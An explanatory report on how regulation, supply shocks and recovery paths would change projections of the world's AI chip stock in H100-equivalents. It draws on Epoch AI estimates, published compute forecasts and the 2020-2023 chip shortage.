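# How regulation and supply shocks would change the projected stock of AI chips

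## The stock of AI chips and how it is projected

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built to train and run artificial intelligence models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Others include Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend line. The number and speed of the world's AI chips affect how large a model a company can train and how many people can use it afterwards, so forecasts of AI progress usually include a forecast of chips. Most of these forecasts extend recent growth and assume that no government or disaster disrupts it. To estimate the effect of a trade ban, an earthquake or a treaty, analysts need to compare the number of chips the world would have with the event to the number it would have without it. The projection without the event is the baseline, and it starts from a count of the chips that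 exist today.

### What the count covers

*AI Chip Sales*, an open database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), because a chip from 2025 may do eight times the work of one from 2020. The unit is named after the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The database divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. 8-bit numbers are short, and large AI developers now use them widely. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

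A chip runs below its specified peak speed when it has to wait for its memory or for data from other chips. According to *AI chips*, Epoch AI's page of collected findings, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. H100e therefore understate recent progress in agentic inference.

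The stock is the total computing power of all AI chips delivered and not yet retired. Sales are the computing power added to it in a quarter or a year. Epoch AI counts a chip from delivery, but the chip joins the operating stock only once someone has installed it in a data centre and connected it to power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of these were running; if it takes two, about 12 million were. CoreWeave, a cloud company, described a lag of about three months in May 2025 and of only weeks late that year, but Nvidia may book a sale to a server builder well before any cloud company receives the machine. A half-year lag leaves 40 per cent of the stock not yet running only because sales are growing so fast that the latest two quarters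 make up a large part of all sales to date.

### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell, so for Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, Epoch AI starts from revenue. Each quarter, Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware separately from networking equipment. Computing revenue was $111.0 billion between February and October 2025. Epoch AI splits this sum among chip models, partly using what Nvidia's managers tell investors, then divides each model's share by an average price estimated from press reports and analysts. For the B300, Nvidia's leading chip of late 2025, this gives about 541,000 units (1.37 million H100e) in the third quarter of 2025, at about $43,000 each.

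The estimate is weakest on prices, because Nvidia sells some chips singly and others inside complete servers. Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a partial check. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its successor, the H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's Blackwell figure is 15 per cent below Huang's, and because each Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e, the two errors together would make the estimate of the world stock about 5 per cent too low.

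Other makers disclose less. Epoch AI estimates TPU numbers from the revenue of Broadcom, the company that arranges their production, and a model of what each chip costs to make. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. It is least confident in its Amazon figures, which rest on one disclosure, some known data centres and limited analyst coverage. Most of its 90 per cent intervals extend to about 1.5 times the central estimate and as far below it. A consistent error of this kind shifts the estimated stock in every year but affects growth rates less.

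Epoch AI does not deduct retired chips from the stock. It assumes a typical life of three to six years, and in a stock that triples every year, chips more than three years old make up only 1/27 of the total, less than 4 per cent. But if sales stopped for two years, new chips would no longer dilute the share of old ones, and retirements would begin to shrink the total, so a scenario with a long interruption has to include retirements.

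### The supply chain

Production begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines for it. The silicon comes as thin polished discs called wafers, and the largest suppliers are two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO. A fab, or chip factory, builds up the circuits on each wafer layer by layer. Nvidia owns no fabs, so TSMC of Taiwan makes its processors. TSMC also makes Google's TPUs. Dean (2025) put TSMC's market share at about 90 per cent in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

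AI processors need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies (bare pieces of silicon) placed beside the processor. Dean estimates that SK Hynix of South Korea held about 60 per cent of the HBM market, ahead of Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one chip, and TSMC leads here too, with a process called CoWoS. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, HBM and packaging, rather than processor dies, limited the output of AI chips in 2025.

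Finished chips go into servers. Nvidia sells some servers complete, but firms such as Dell and Supermicro, or the cloud companies themselves, appear to assemble most of them. The servers are then installed in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The last input is electricity, which comes from local utilities or on-site generators, and no supplier dominates it worldwide. Lead times range from weeks for installing a server to years for building a large data centre.

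By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of total computing power, and Google's and Amazon's account for much of the rest. Competition among these chip designers offers less protection against supply shocks than it seems to, because they all order their chips from TSMC.

### Growth of sales and growth of the stock

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold per quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the H100 arrived just after ChatGPT set off a rush for chips, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, by July 2026. In November Epoch AI reported that Broadcom's TPU shipments had doubled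 from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents.

In January 2026 Epoch AI had given a higher figure, 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.7 to 4.1. It presented this as growth in total computing capacity but fitted the trend to quarterly sales, as it did in October, so the two figures measure the same thing. The January figure is higher because its trend starts in 2022 and includes the surge of 2023, while the October trend starts in 2024. In the January sales table, sales rose almost sixfold from the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023, then grew about 2.6 times a year from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025.

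The table also includes makers other than Nvidia and Google only from 2024, which slightly raises the measured growth rate. Epoch AI put their share of production at under 10 per cent at that point, though the H100e figures in the table add up to about a quarter. Leaving these makers out lowers growth between mid-2022 and the third quarter of 2025 only from 3.4 to 3.2 times a year. For a projection that starts in 2026, 2.5 times a year is the better rate, because the 2023 surge started from a very low base and can't be repeated.

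The stock's growth factor over a year is one plus the year's sales divided by the stock at the start of the year. Epoch AI's table adds up to about 6.9 million H100e by the end of 2024. Sales of about 13 million in 2025 then nearly tripled the stock, to 20 million, while yearly sales grew less, by a factor of 2.7 on Epoch AI's figures. If sales stayed at 13 million in 2026, the stock would still reach 33 million. If sales instead keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth slows towards the same rate, to about 2.6 times in 2026 and 2.5 times in 2027.

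### Gigawatts or H100e

Many forecasts measure AI computing power in gigawatts (GW) of electricity instead of H100e. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. The chips alone account for about 12 GW, which Epoch AI multiplies by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building. With a multiplier of two, which Epoch AI uses elsewhere as a rough rule, the total would be about 24 GW, so comparing two forecasts in gigawatts requires first checking what each one includes.

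The larger difference comes from progress in chip design. The table below shows each chip's rated power per H100e, calculated from Epoch AI's sales table.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Rated power (watts) | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 | 1,270 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 700 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | 1,200 | 475 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.53 | 1,400 | 554 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 | 960 | 412 |
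| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 700 | 912 |

A fleet therefore grows faster in H100e than in gigawatts when newer chips replace or outnumber its older ones. OpenAI's computing fleet roughly tripled each year in gigawatts, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. In H100e, it quadrupled each year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). China's share of the chip stock is also about twice as large in gigawatts as in H100e, because its domestic chips need more power for the same work.

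The International Energy Agency tracks data centre sites by satellite instead of counting chips. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months, which is growth by a factor of at least 2.1 a year. This fits the sales data reasonably well after adjusting for the falling power per H100e.

### Three projections

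Dean's April 2025 forecast is old enough to check. It projected that the stock would grow about 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean got this rate by assuming that chips would improve 1.35 times a year for the same area of silicon, in line with the historical trend, and that the area produced would grow 1.65 times a year. Packaging and HBM limited the growth in area. Dean expected the capacity of both to double yearly but divided that growth by 1.2 because each new generation is harder to make. Wafer supply would not limit production until after 2027, when it would slow production growth to about 1.25 times a year.

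Dean projected a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million is well within the projection's error bands, and Dean also correctly identified packaging and HBM as the bottleneck. But Dean projected that the stock would grow only 2.1 times in 2025, when it nearly tripled, because the projection started from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, more than Epoch AI's table shows. Dean also projected that data-centre spending would reach $1 trillion in 2027, while Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach that annual rate in 2026. Dean's power forecast for 2025 was 15 GW, half of Epoch AI's 30 GW, mainly because Dean assumed far less power for each H100e.

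Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that AI computing power will grow from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to around 370 GW at the end of 2031, with growth slowing from 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times. It treats EUV lithography as the main constraint. About 700 EUV machines by 2031 could in theory produce 780 to 870 GW of AI computing power from 2026 onwards, and half of that capacity would yield 390 to 430 GW, slightly more than the forecast requires. The slower path follows a newer compute forecast by the AI Futures Project, which Europe 2031 describes as forthcoming.

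The final rate of 1.25 applies to the stock rather than to annual sales. A stock that grows 1.25 times to reach 370 GW gains 74 GW in its last year, about 30 per cent more than the average of 57 GW over the six years. Because growth of the stock is still slowing at that point, sales measured in power would be rising by less than 25 per cent a year. If power per H100e keeps falling as fast as it did in OpenAI's fleet, the twelvefold rise in gigawatts would mean a rise of about seventy times in H100e, to roughly 1.4 billion. That estimate rests on only two years of data from one company, and the efficiency gains may well slow too.

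Epoch AI's outlook of May 2026 covers a shorter span and is based on spending. Spending by the largest cloud companies was growing about 70 per cent a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Together these rates imply growth of 2.2 times a year. Epoch AI gave a range of two to three times and thought 2025's near-tripling was likely to be repeated in 2026. It did not consider that pace guaranteed after 2026, because AI capital spending was already near 1 per cent of gross world product. On this view, funding could limit growth before the supply of lithography machines does.

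The choice among these assumptions makes fairly little difference over the next two years. Starting from a stock of 20 million H100e and sales of 13 million in 2025, sales growth of 2.2 times a year gives a stock of about 110 million by the end of 2027, and growth of 2.5 times gives about 135 million. Dean's figure of 100 million, which looked high in 2025, is now below both.

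## How a slowdown or shock scenario is specified

Descriptions of a disrupted build-out often lack the specific chip count and date that a baseline gives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, describes a future in which AI progress slows, partly because bottlenecks in hardware, infrastructure and energy limit how fast developers can add computing power. This may well happen, but the description isn't detailed enough to calculate a stock of chips. To get a number, an analyst has to specify where in the supply chain the disruption starts and when, how much of the baseline's sales it removes and for how long, and how sales recover. The number also depends on which countries and firms the disruption affects and on what buyers do before and after it. The analyst then assigns the scenario a probability to show how much weight the result deserves.

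### What a scenario has to state

The effect of a supply shock depends on which step of the supply chain it hits, because AI companies' share of the market varies widely between steps. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic (processor) dies. If an accident removed 30 per cent of packaging capacity, AI chip makers would lose nearly 30 per cent of their output, because other users would have little capacity to give up. If it removed 30 per cent of advanced logic production instead, AI chip makers could in principle avoid any loss by outbidding phone makers for the remaining dies.

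Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the steps on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of firms' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. HBM scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and leading-edge lithography 10,000. Where the score is high, one accident or government decision can remove most of the supply. Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing an input altogether, because each input is too small a part of the final cost for a price rise to matter much. A scenario should therefore give its depth as a quantity of chips. But a high score doesn't always mean a large immediate loss. If ASML stopped delivering lithography machines, fabs would keep making chips with the machines they own, and the damage would appear a year or two later as slower growth.

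The start date of a scenario affects when the loss appears and how many chips are lost. In its work on chip components, Epoch AI assumes that finished wafers leave the fab about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. Halting a fab on 1 January would therefore start to reduce sales in mid-March. Installation takes another one or two quarters, so the loss would reach the operating stock between June and September. Because sales grow so fast, a halt that starts a year later removes 2.5 times as many chips, though the percentage shortfall is the same.

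Depth is how far sales are below the baseline, which keeps rising during the event. If sales stay level for six months, they end up 37 per cent below a baseline that grows 2.5-fold a year.

An analyst also has to say whose chips count, because the same event can lower China's stock and raise everyone else's. Chips that Nvidia designed for China made up about 15 per cent of its sales while it could legally export them, according to Epoch AI. By 2024 these chips were slow. In Epoch AI's sales table for the third quarter of that year, the China-specific H20 accounts for 14 per cent of Nvidia's AI chip revenue but only 5 per cent of the computing power it sold. A ban on the H20 would have cut the computing power Nvidia sold worldwide by at most that 5 per cent, and by less if Nvidia had used the factory capacity for other chips. In March 2026, after uncertainty over regulation stalled sales of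 the faster H200 to China, Nvidia moved that chip's capacity at TSMC to its new Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

Buyers who see a rule coming may stockpile, which moves sales forward, so comparing the quarters just before and after the rule exaggerates how much it reduced sales. Sellers also hold stock. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. That was a little over two weeks of world sales at the pace of late 2025, enough to cover a brief stoppage but not one of six months. After a shock, buyers may outbid other users of the same factories. They may also order more than they need in the hope of receiving some of it, which leads manufacturers to overestimate demand.

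A probability has to refer to a period, because a 3 per cent chance each year becomes a 14 per cent chance over five years. It is best reported separately from the size of the loss. A 14 per cent chance of a 37 per cent shortfall averages out to a 5 per cent shortfall, but the actual shortfall would be either 37 per cent or zero.

"A Taiwan crisis" is a vague scenario. An analysis in Insurance Journal (2026) more precisely distinguishes between a war, a blockade and a détente. It estimates that a war would cost China 11 per cent of its GDP in the first year, the United States 6.6 per cent and South Korea 23 per cent. But these GDP losses can't be converted into numbers of AI chips. The table below specifies a blockade in enough detail to calculate its effect on the number of chips. The values are illustrations, not forecasts.

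| What to state | Example: a blockade of Taiwan |
|---|---|
| Step | Processors and packaging from TSMC's plants in Taiwan; South Korea continues to make HBM |
| Start | Exports stop on 1 January 2028 |
| Depth | 90 per cent of the world's baseline AI chip sales |
| Duration | Six months |
| Recovery path | Growth from the level of December 2027, because TSMC could not expand during the blockade |
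| Countries and firms | Everyone who buys chips from TSMC's plants in Taiwan; production in mainland China continues |
| Buyers beforehand | No stockpiling, because the blockade comes without warning |
| Buyers afterwards | AI companies outbid phone makers for advanced wafers from other countries |
| Probability | 2 per cent a year |

A war that destroyed the plants could have the same depth as this blockade but would differ in duration and recovery path.

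### The arithmetic of a halt

Suppose that sales grow by a constant factor each year, written e^g, and that nobody retires any chips. At Epoch AI's rate of 2.5 times a year, g is the natural logarithm of 2.5, or 0.916. The stock is the sum of all past sales. Since the integral of e^(gt) is e^(gt)/g, this sum is

stock = yearly sales / g

where "yearly sales" means the current pace of sales, expressed per year. At this growth rate the stock equals about 1.09 years of sales at the current pace, and about half of it is less than nine months old.

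Sales have not always grown at exactly this rate, but the formula fits recent data well. It implies that 20 per cent of the stock arrived in the latest quarter, which matches Epoch AI's estimates that the total rose from 16 million to 20 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025.

If all sales stop for d years, the stock stays constant while the baseline grows by a factor of e^(gd), so the shortfall at the end is 1 − e^(−gd). In six months the baseline grows by a factor of 1.58, so the shortfall is 37 per cent. The delay is six months, because the stock at the end equals the baseline when the halt began. If only some sales are lost, the shortfall is proportional to the fraction lost, so losing half of baseline sales for six months leaves a shortfall of 18 per cent.

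If the stock grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would reach about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 84 million in the middle of 2027. If sales stopped for the first half of 2027, the stock in July would be 31 million H100e lower than projected, a shortfall about 1.5 times the size of the stock at the end of 2025.

A shortfall is equivalent to a delay of −ln(1 − shortfall)/g years, where g is the continuous annual growth rate. If growth is 2.5 times a year, a 10 per cent shortfall is a delay of about six weeks, and a 50 per cent shortfall is a delay of nine months.

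### Two recovery paths

If sales return to the old baseline in July 2027, the shortfall stays at 31 million H100e. A year later, the baseline stock is 2.5 times as large, so the shortfall is only 15 per cent of it and the delay has shrunk to two months. After another year, the shortfall is 6 per cent and the delay is less than a month.

If growth instead resumes from the level at which it stopped, sales in July 2027 equal the baseline's January sales, and everything after that happens six months late. As long as growth continues at the old rate, the shortfall stays at 37 per cent and the delay at six months, but the absolute shortfall rises from 31 million to 79 million H100e within a year.

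The next table compares these paths for a total halt and for a loss of half of baseline sales, each lasting six months.

| Depth | Sales restart at | Shortfall at the end | One year later | Two years later | Delay two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The old baseline | 37% | 15% | 6% | 0.8 months |
| 100% | The level before the halt | 37% | 37% | 37% | 6 months |
| 50% | The old baseline | 18% | 7% | 3% | 0.4 months |
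| 50% | The level before the cut | 18% | 29% | 34% | 5.4 months |

An event that halves sales and loses six months of growth leaves a larger shortfall a year later (29 per cent) than one that stops all sales but is followed by a full recovery (15 per cent). The depth of the event, meaning the share of sales lost, determines how many chips are missing when it ends, and whether that number keeps rising depends on the recovery path. The recovery path therefore matters more than depth for any date more than a few months after the event.

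The effect of a halt also depends on the growth rate. At 3.3 times a year, the rate Epoch AI gave in January 2026, a six-month halt leaves a shortfall of 45 per cent, which falls to 14 per cent after a year back on the old baseline. At 1.25 times a year, the rate at which Europe 2031's forecast ends, the shortfall is only 11 per cent, but it shrinks much more slowly. After a year, the stock is still nearly five months behind, compared with about six weeks at the faster rate.

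Sales can exceed the baseline after an interruption. If a rule blocks deliveries while factories keep working, chips pile up in warehouses, and buyers can receive the whole backlog once the rule ends. A pause in AI development has a similar effect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses its research while its computing power continues to grow. When the lab resumes, it has more computing power and gets through the later stages faster than it would have without the pause. A halt in production doesn't build up a reserve of chips, so an analyst has to distinguish a ban on using or delivering chips from a ban on making them.

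### A lasting cut in growth

A shortage or a regulation may slow growth without stopping sales. If the stock grows by a factor of 1.5 a year for two years, it reaches 2.25 times its original size, while a baseline growing by a factor of 2.5 a year reaches 6.25 times. The stock is then 64 per cent below the baseline and 13 months behind it, more than twice the delay from a six-month total halt. Both the percentage shortfall and the delay stay the same if growth then returns to the baseline rate.

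This calculation implies that sales drop by 56 per cent on the first day, because a stock that grows 1.5 times a year needs yearly sales of only 0.405 times its size, compared with 0.916 times in the baseline. If the growth of sales slows to 1.5 times a year instead, starting from their current level, the stock reaches 3.8 times its original size after two years, a shortfall of 39 per cent. Sales are by then 64 per cent below their own baseline. Even if they start growing 2.5 times a year again, the stock's shortfall widens to 54 per cent a year later and keeps approaching 64 per cent. A scenario in which "growth falls to 1.5 times" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether that rate applies to the stock or to sales.

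Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, base their slowdown scenario on OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing power up to 2030. They assume that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps growing at its 2018–2025 pace. They convert the result into progress on the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The slowdown in OpenAI's projections then delays the arrival of agents that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. If the agents have to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years.

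Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed. This result depends on the strong assumption that only computing power limits research on better algorithms, which rules out AI systems speeding up that research on existing chips. Tests on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, were broadly consistent with the model, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider them decisive. The scenario also describes a slowdown at OpenAI rather than worldwide, and one company's stock of chips can grow faster than the world's if the company buys a larger share.

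### What sets the recovery path

Whether sales return to the baseline depends largely on whether the industry kept expanding during the interruption. A power cut or a dispute over export licences leaves the machines intact, and builders may keep working on the next fab. If construction and machine deliveries also stop, manufacturers restart with the capacity they had when the interruption began. If the event destroys capacity, sales restart even lower and stay there until manufacturers replace what was lost.

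In a 2025 essay on why growth in computing power might slow, Epoch AI estimated how long such replacements take. The table shows the lead time for each way of adding computing power and how much a single AI lab would have to invest for that lead time to become the main constraint.

| Main constraint | Lab's investment in computing power | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
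| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Substantially upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

The two years for an upgrade include a wait of 12 to 18 months for new machines, mostly from ASML, plus the time to install them and get most of the chips to work. Building a new fab takes about three years at TSMC's site in Arizona, and permits and preparation can add more. CNAS gives a somewhat shorter range for additional fabs, two to four years and sometimes longer. In a baseline that grows 2.5 times a year, sales rise more than sixfold in two years, so an industry that spends those two years replacing its machines falls far behind the baseline.

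Epoch AI summarizes the table with the rule that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. The rule implies a slowdown even without a shock, because investors want to see returns from one round of spending before they pay for a larger one. When Epoch AI wrote the essay, OpenAI had computing power worth over $15 billion, and the trend pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. Growing from $15 billion to a trillion dollars takes less than two tenfold increases, so the rule alone would add only about two years. Epoch AI's estimated delay is about five years because it lets the delays accumulate as investment grows.

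Epoch AI is unsure how large the effect is. It considers it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months "instead of 8 months", but elsewhere in the same essay it puts the figure at about a year. The table supports the higher figure, since $30 million and $300 billion are four tenfold steps apart and the lead times differ by four to five years. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for faster construction. These examples concern data centres more than chip factories, so Colossus is weak evidence of how fast anyone could replace a leading-edge chip factory.

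The predicted slowdown had not reached OpenAI by 2026. The essay puts the growth of OpenAI's computing power at 2.2 times a year, based on its spending. According to Epoch AI's later work, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. OpenAI can grow this fast partly because it uses only a small share of the world's chips. The industry as a whole can't avoid fab lead times in the same way.

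Lead times limit how fast supply can recover, but manufacturers may choose to recover more slowly. CNAS points out that TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the rush for AI chips. They had overbuilt after the pandemic, when customers placed duplicate orders, and feared doing so again. After a shock, a manufacturer that doubts demand will last could also hold back investment. Sales would then follow the lower path even if no equipment had been damaged.

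### Whether a strained supply chain can absorb a shock

A factory with idle capacity can make up for lost output. TSMC makes Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPU v7 on its 3 nm lines. In early 2025 it ran these lines at about 70 per cent of capacity, so it could have raised output by 43 per cent and made up six months of lost production in about 14 months. Since late 2025 it has run them near or above 100 per cent, partly by postponing maintenance, according to CNAS. That leaves no spare capacity for catching up, and the postponed maintenance may make breakdowns more likely.

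AI companies are also less able to gain supply by outbidding other buyers than they were in 2025. They then used such a small share of the world's advanced logic dies that phone makers could have given up a lot of supply to them. CNAS reports that AI chips are now running into TSMC's total capacity on certain lines and that AI accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, the memory used in HBM. TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even at lower prices, and long-term contracts tie up more. AI companies can still take some supply from other industries. Analysts expected memory shortages to shrink the smartphone market by 13 per cent and the PC market by 11 per cent in 2026. But the more supply AI companies take now, the less they can take in an emergency, so a scenario for 2028 should not assume they could divert as much as in 2025.

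Excess demand does help the recovery in one respect. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand for advanced chips was about three times what the company could produce, and customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028. Some of these orders may be duplicates, but a repaired plant could probably still sell everything it made while the backlog lasts.

A shock to a production step with spare capacity may not reduce chip sales, because only the tightest step limits them. Packaging was one of the bottlenecks in 2025, but CNAS reports that by May 2026 it was easing, and logic wafers and memory had become the main constraints. If packaging plants could handle 10 per cent more wafers than the fabs delivered, a fire that destroyed 5 per cent of packaging capacity would leave chip sales unchanged. The same fire in 2023, when packaging was the limit, would have reduced sales.

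The baseline growth rate of 2.5 times a year already reflects existing shortages, because it comes from a period when limited supplies held back output. Subtracting a general "chip shortage" from this baseline counts the same constraint twice. Only additional losses belong in the scenario, such as a fab that stops or an expansion that doesn't open on time. Wei expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027. If new capacity lifts sales above the baseline that year, a halt will remove more chips than growth of 2.5 times a year implies.

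## The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023

In 2021 carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than they had planned because they could not get enough chips, even though chipmakers sold more chips that year than ever. Hardly any of the scarce chips were AI chips, but the episode shows how long a chip shortage can last, which buyers lose out, and how a shortage can turn into a glut.

### From cancelled orders to a glut

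Some chips were hard to get even before the pandemic. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that manufacturers already had trouble buying machines for making older types of chip, while electric cars and 5G networks were raising demand. Carmakers closed plants in spring 2020 and cancelled chip orders, while people who now worked and studied at home bought computers. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2021), chip sales for computers rose 21.2 per cent in 2020. Sales for cars swung sharply during the year but fell only 0.3 per cent overall.

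When carmakers wanted chips again, other customers had already booked the fabs' capacity. Covid-19 lockdowns, a freeze in Texas and a fire at the Japanese chipmaker Renesas then cut supply further. Buyers began ordering more than they needed, and some placed the same order with several suppliers.

Demand for phones and personal computers weakened in 2022, and buyers with full warehouses ordered less. World chip sales still set an annual record, but fourth-quarter sales were 14.7 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *China accounted for one third of total semiconductor sales in 2022* (2023). By mid-2023 customers were using up their stocks and chip factories were running below capacity, according to *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments Rise in Q2 2023* (2023) by SEMI, the trade association of companies that supply chip factories.

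### How orders grow along a supply chain

Orders for chips vary more than sales of the products that contain them. Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect, and it arises even when every firm behaves sensibly.

Suppose shops sell 100 laptops a month, each with one chip. The laptop maker keeps two months' worth of chips (200) in stock, and so does the distributor that supplies it. Laptop sales then rise to 110 a month. The laptop maker now wants a stock of 220, so it orders 130 chips, 110 to replace those it used and 20 to enlarge its stock. The distributor assumes monthly demand is now 130 and wants a stock of 260, so it orders 130 chips to replace those it sold and 60 to enlarge its stock. The chipmaker therefore receives orders for 190 chips, 90 per cent more than before, although laptop sales rose by only 10 per cent.

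The next month, laptop sales stay at 110 and the laptop maker orders 110 chips. The distributor now needs a stock of only 220, 40 less than it has, so it orders 70. Orders to the chipmaker have gone from 100 to 190 to 70, although laptop sales rose once and never fell.

If each firm keeps k months of sales in stock, a change in demand grows by a factor of 1 + k at each step of the supply chain and (1 + k)ⁿ over n steps, which is nine in this example. Real firms smooth their orders, so the actual effect is smaller.

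A fab already running at capacity can't meet a surge of orders, so lead times lengthen, which makes buyers order even more. A firm that uses 1,000 chips a week needs 13,000 on order at any time if the lead time is 13 weeks, and 27,000 if it is 27 weeks. If the lead time lengthens this much within a year, the firm's orders exceed its use by 27 per cent that year. Lead times across the industry lengthened by roughly this much, but over a longer period. When the lead time shortens again, the firm orders 14,000 fewer chips than it uses. Duplicate orders increase the swing, because a buyer who orders from three distributors and takes the first delivery cancels the other two.

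In September 2022, Susquehanna Financial Group analyst Chris Rolland pointed to over-ordering and growing inventories, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Shrank in August, But Some Shortages Drag On* (2022). Six months later, distributors were reluctant to quote shorter lead times because they feared customers would cancel orders, SemiMedia's *Chip lead times continue to shorten* (2023) reported. The published lead times of early 2023 may therefore overstate how long buyers had to wait.

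Inflated orders also make sales hard to forecast. In February 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) expected world chip sales to grow 8.8 per cent that year, according to Reuters' *Global chip sales hit record in 2021, will grow 8.8% in 2022* (2022). That November, the SIA's *State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2022) still cited projections of $618 billion to $633 billion for 2022, though it reported that growth had slowed. Sales came to about $574 billion, 3 per cent more than in 2021.

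### Lead times, stocks and lost vehicles

Susquehanna's average lead time across chip types rose from 12.7 weeks in October 2019 to 26.3 weeks in September 2022, according to TechSpot. SemiMedia's *Chip lead times were significantly shortened in December 2022* (2023) reported a peak of about 27 weeks in May 2022 and a fall to about 24 by December. Bain & Company's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner* uses data from another firm, LevaData, and puts the peak at 36 weeks in January 2022. A year later the LevaData average was 27 weeks, still nearly three times its level before the pandemic. The wait at least doubled in both series, but their peaks are four months apart. Car chips took longer to arrive than either average. Their lead times were three to four months before the pandemic and a year or more in 2021 and 2022, according to Phil Amsrud of S&P Global Mobility, an automotive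 research firm.

The Commerce Department's figures come from a survey it opened in September 2021. More than 150 companies replied, including nearly every major chipmaker. Buyers' median demand for the chips they highlighted was as much as 17 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2019. For the chips that were hardest to get, the median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. Stocks were so low that a two- or three-week closure of a chip plant abroad could stop an American factory.

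The survey is better evidence of how exposed buyers were to their scarcest part than of the size of the overall shortage. According to Knight, in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*, buyers chose which chips to report on, and the stock figure rests on answers from only 25 chip users. The survey therefore doesn't show that the whole economy was down to five days of chips.

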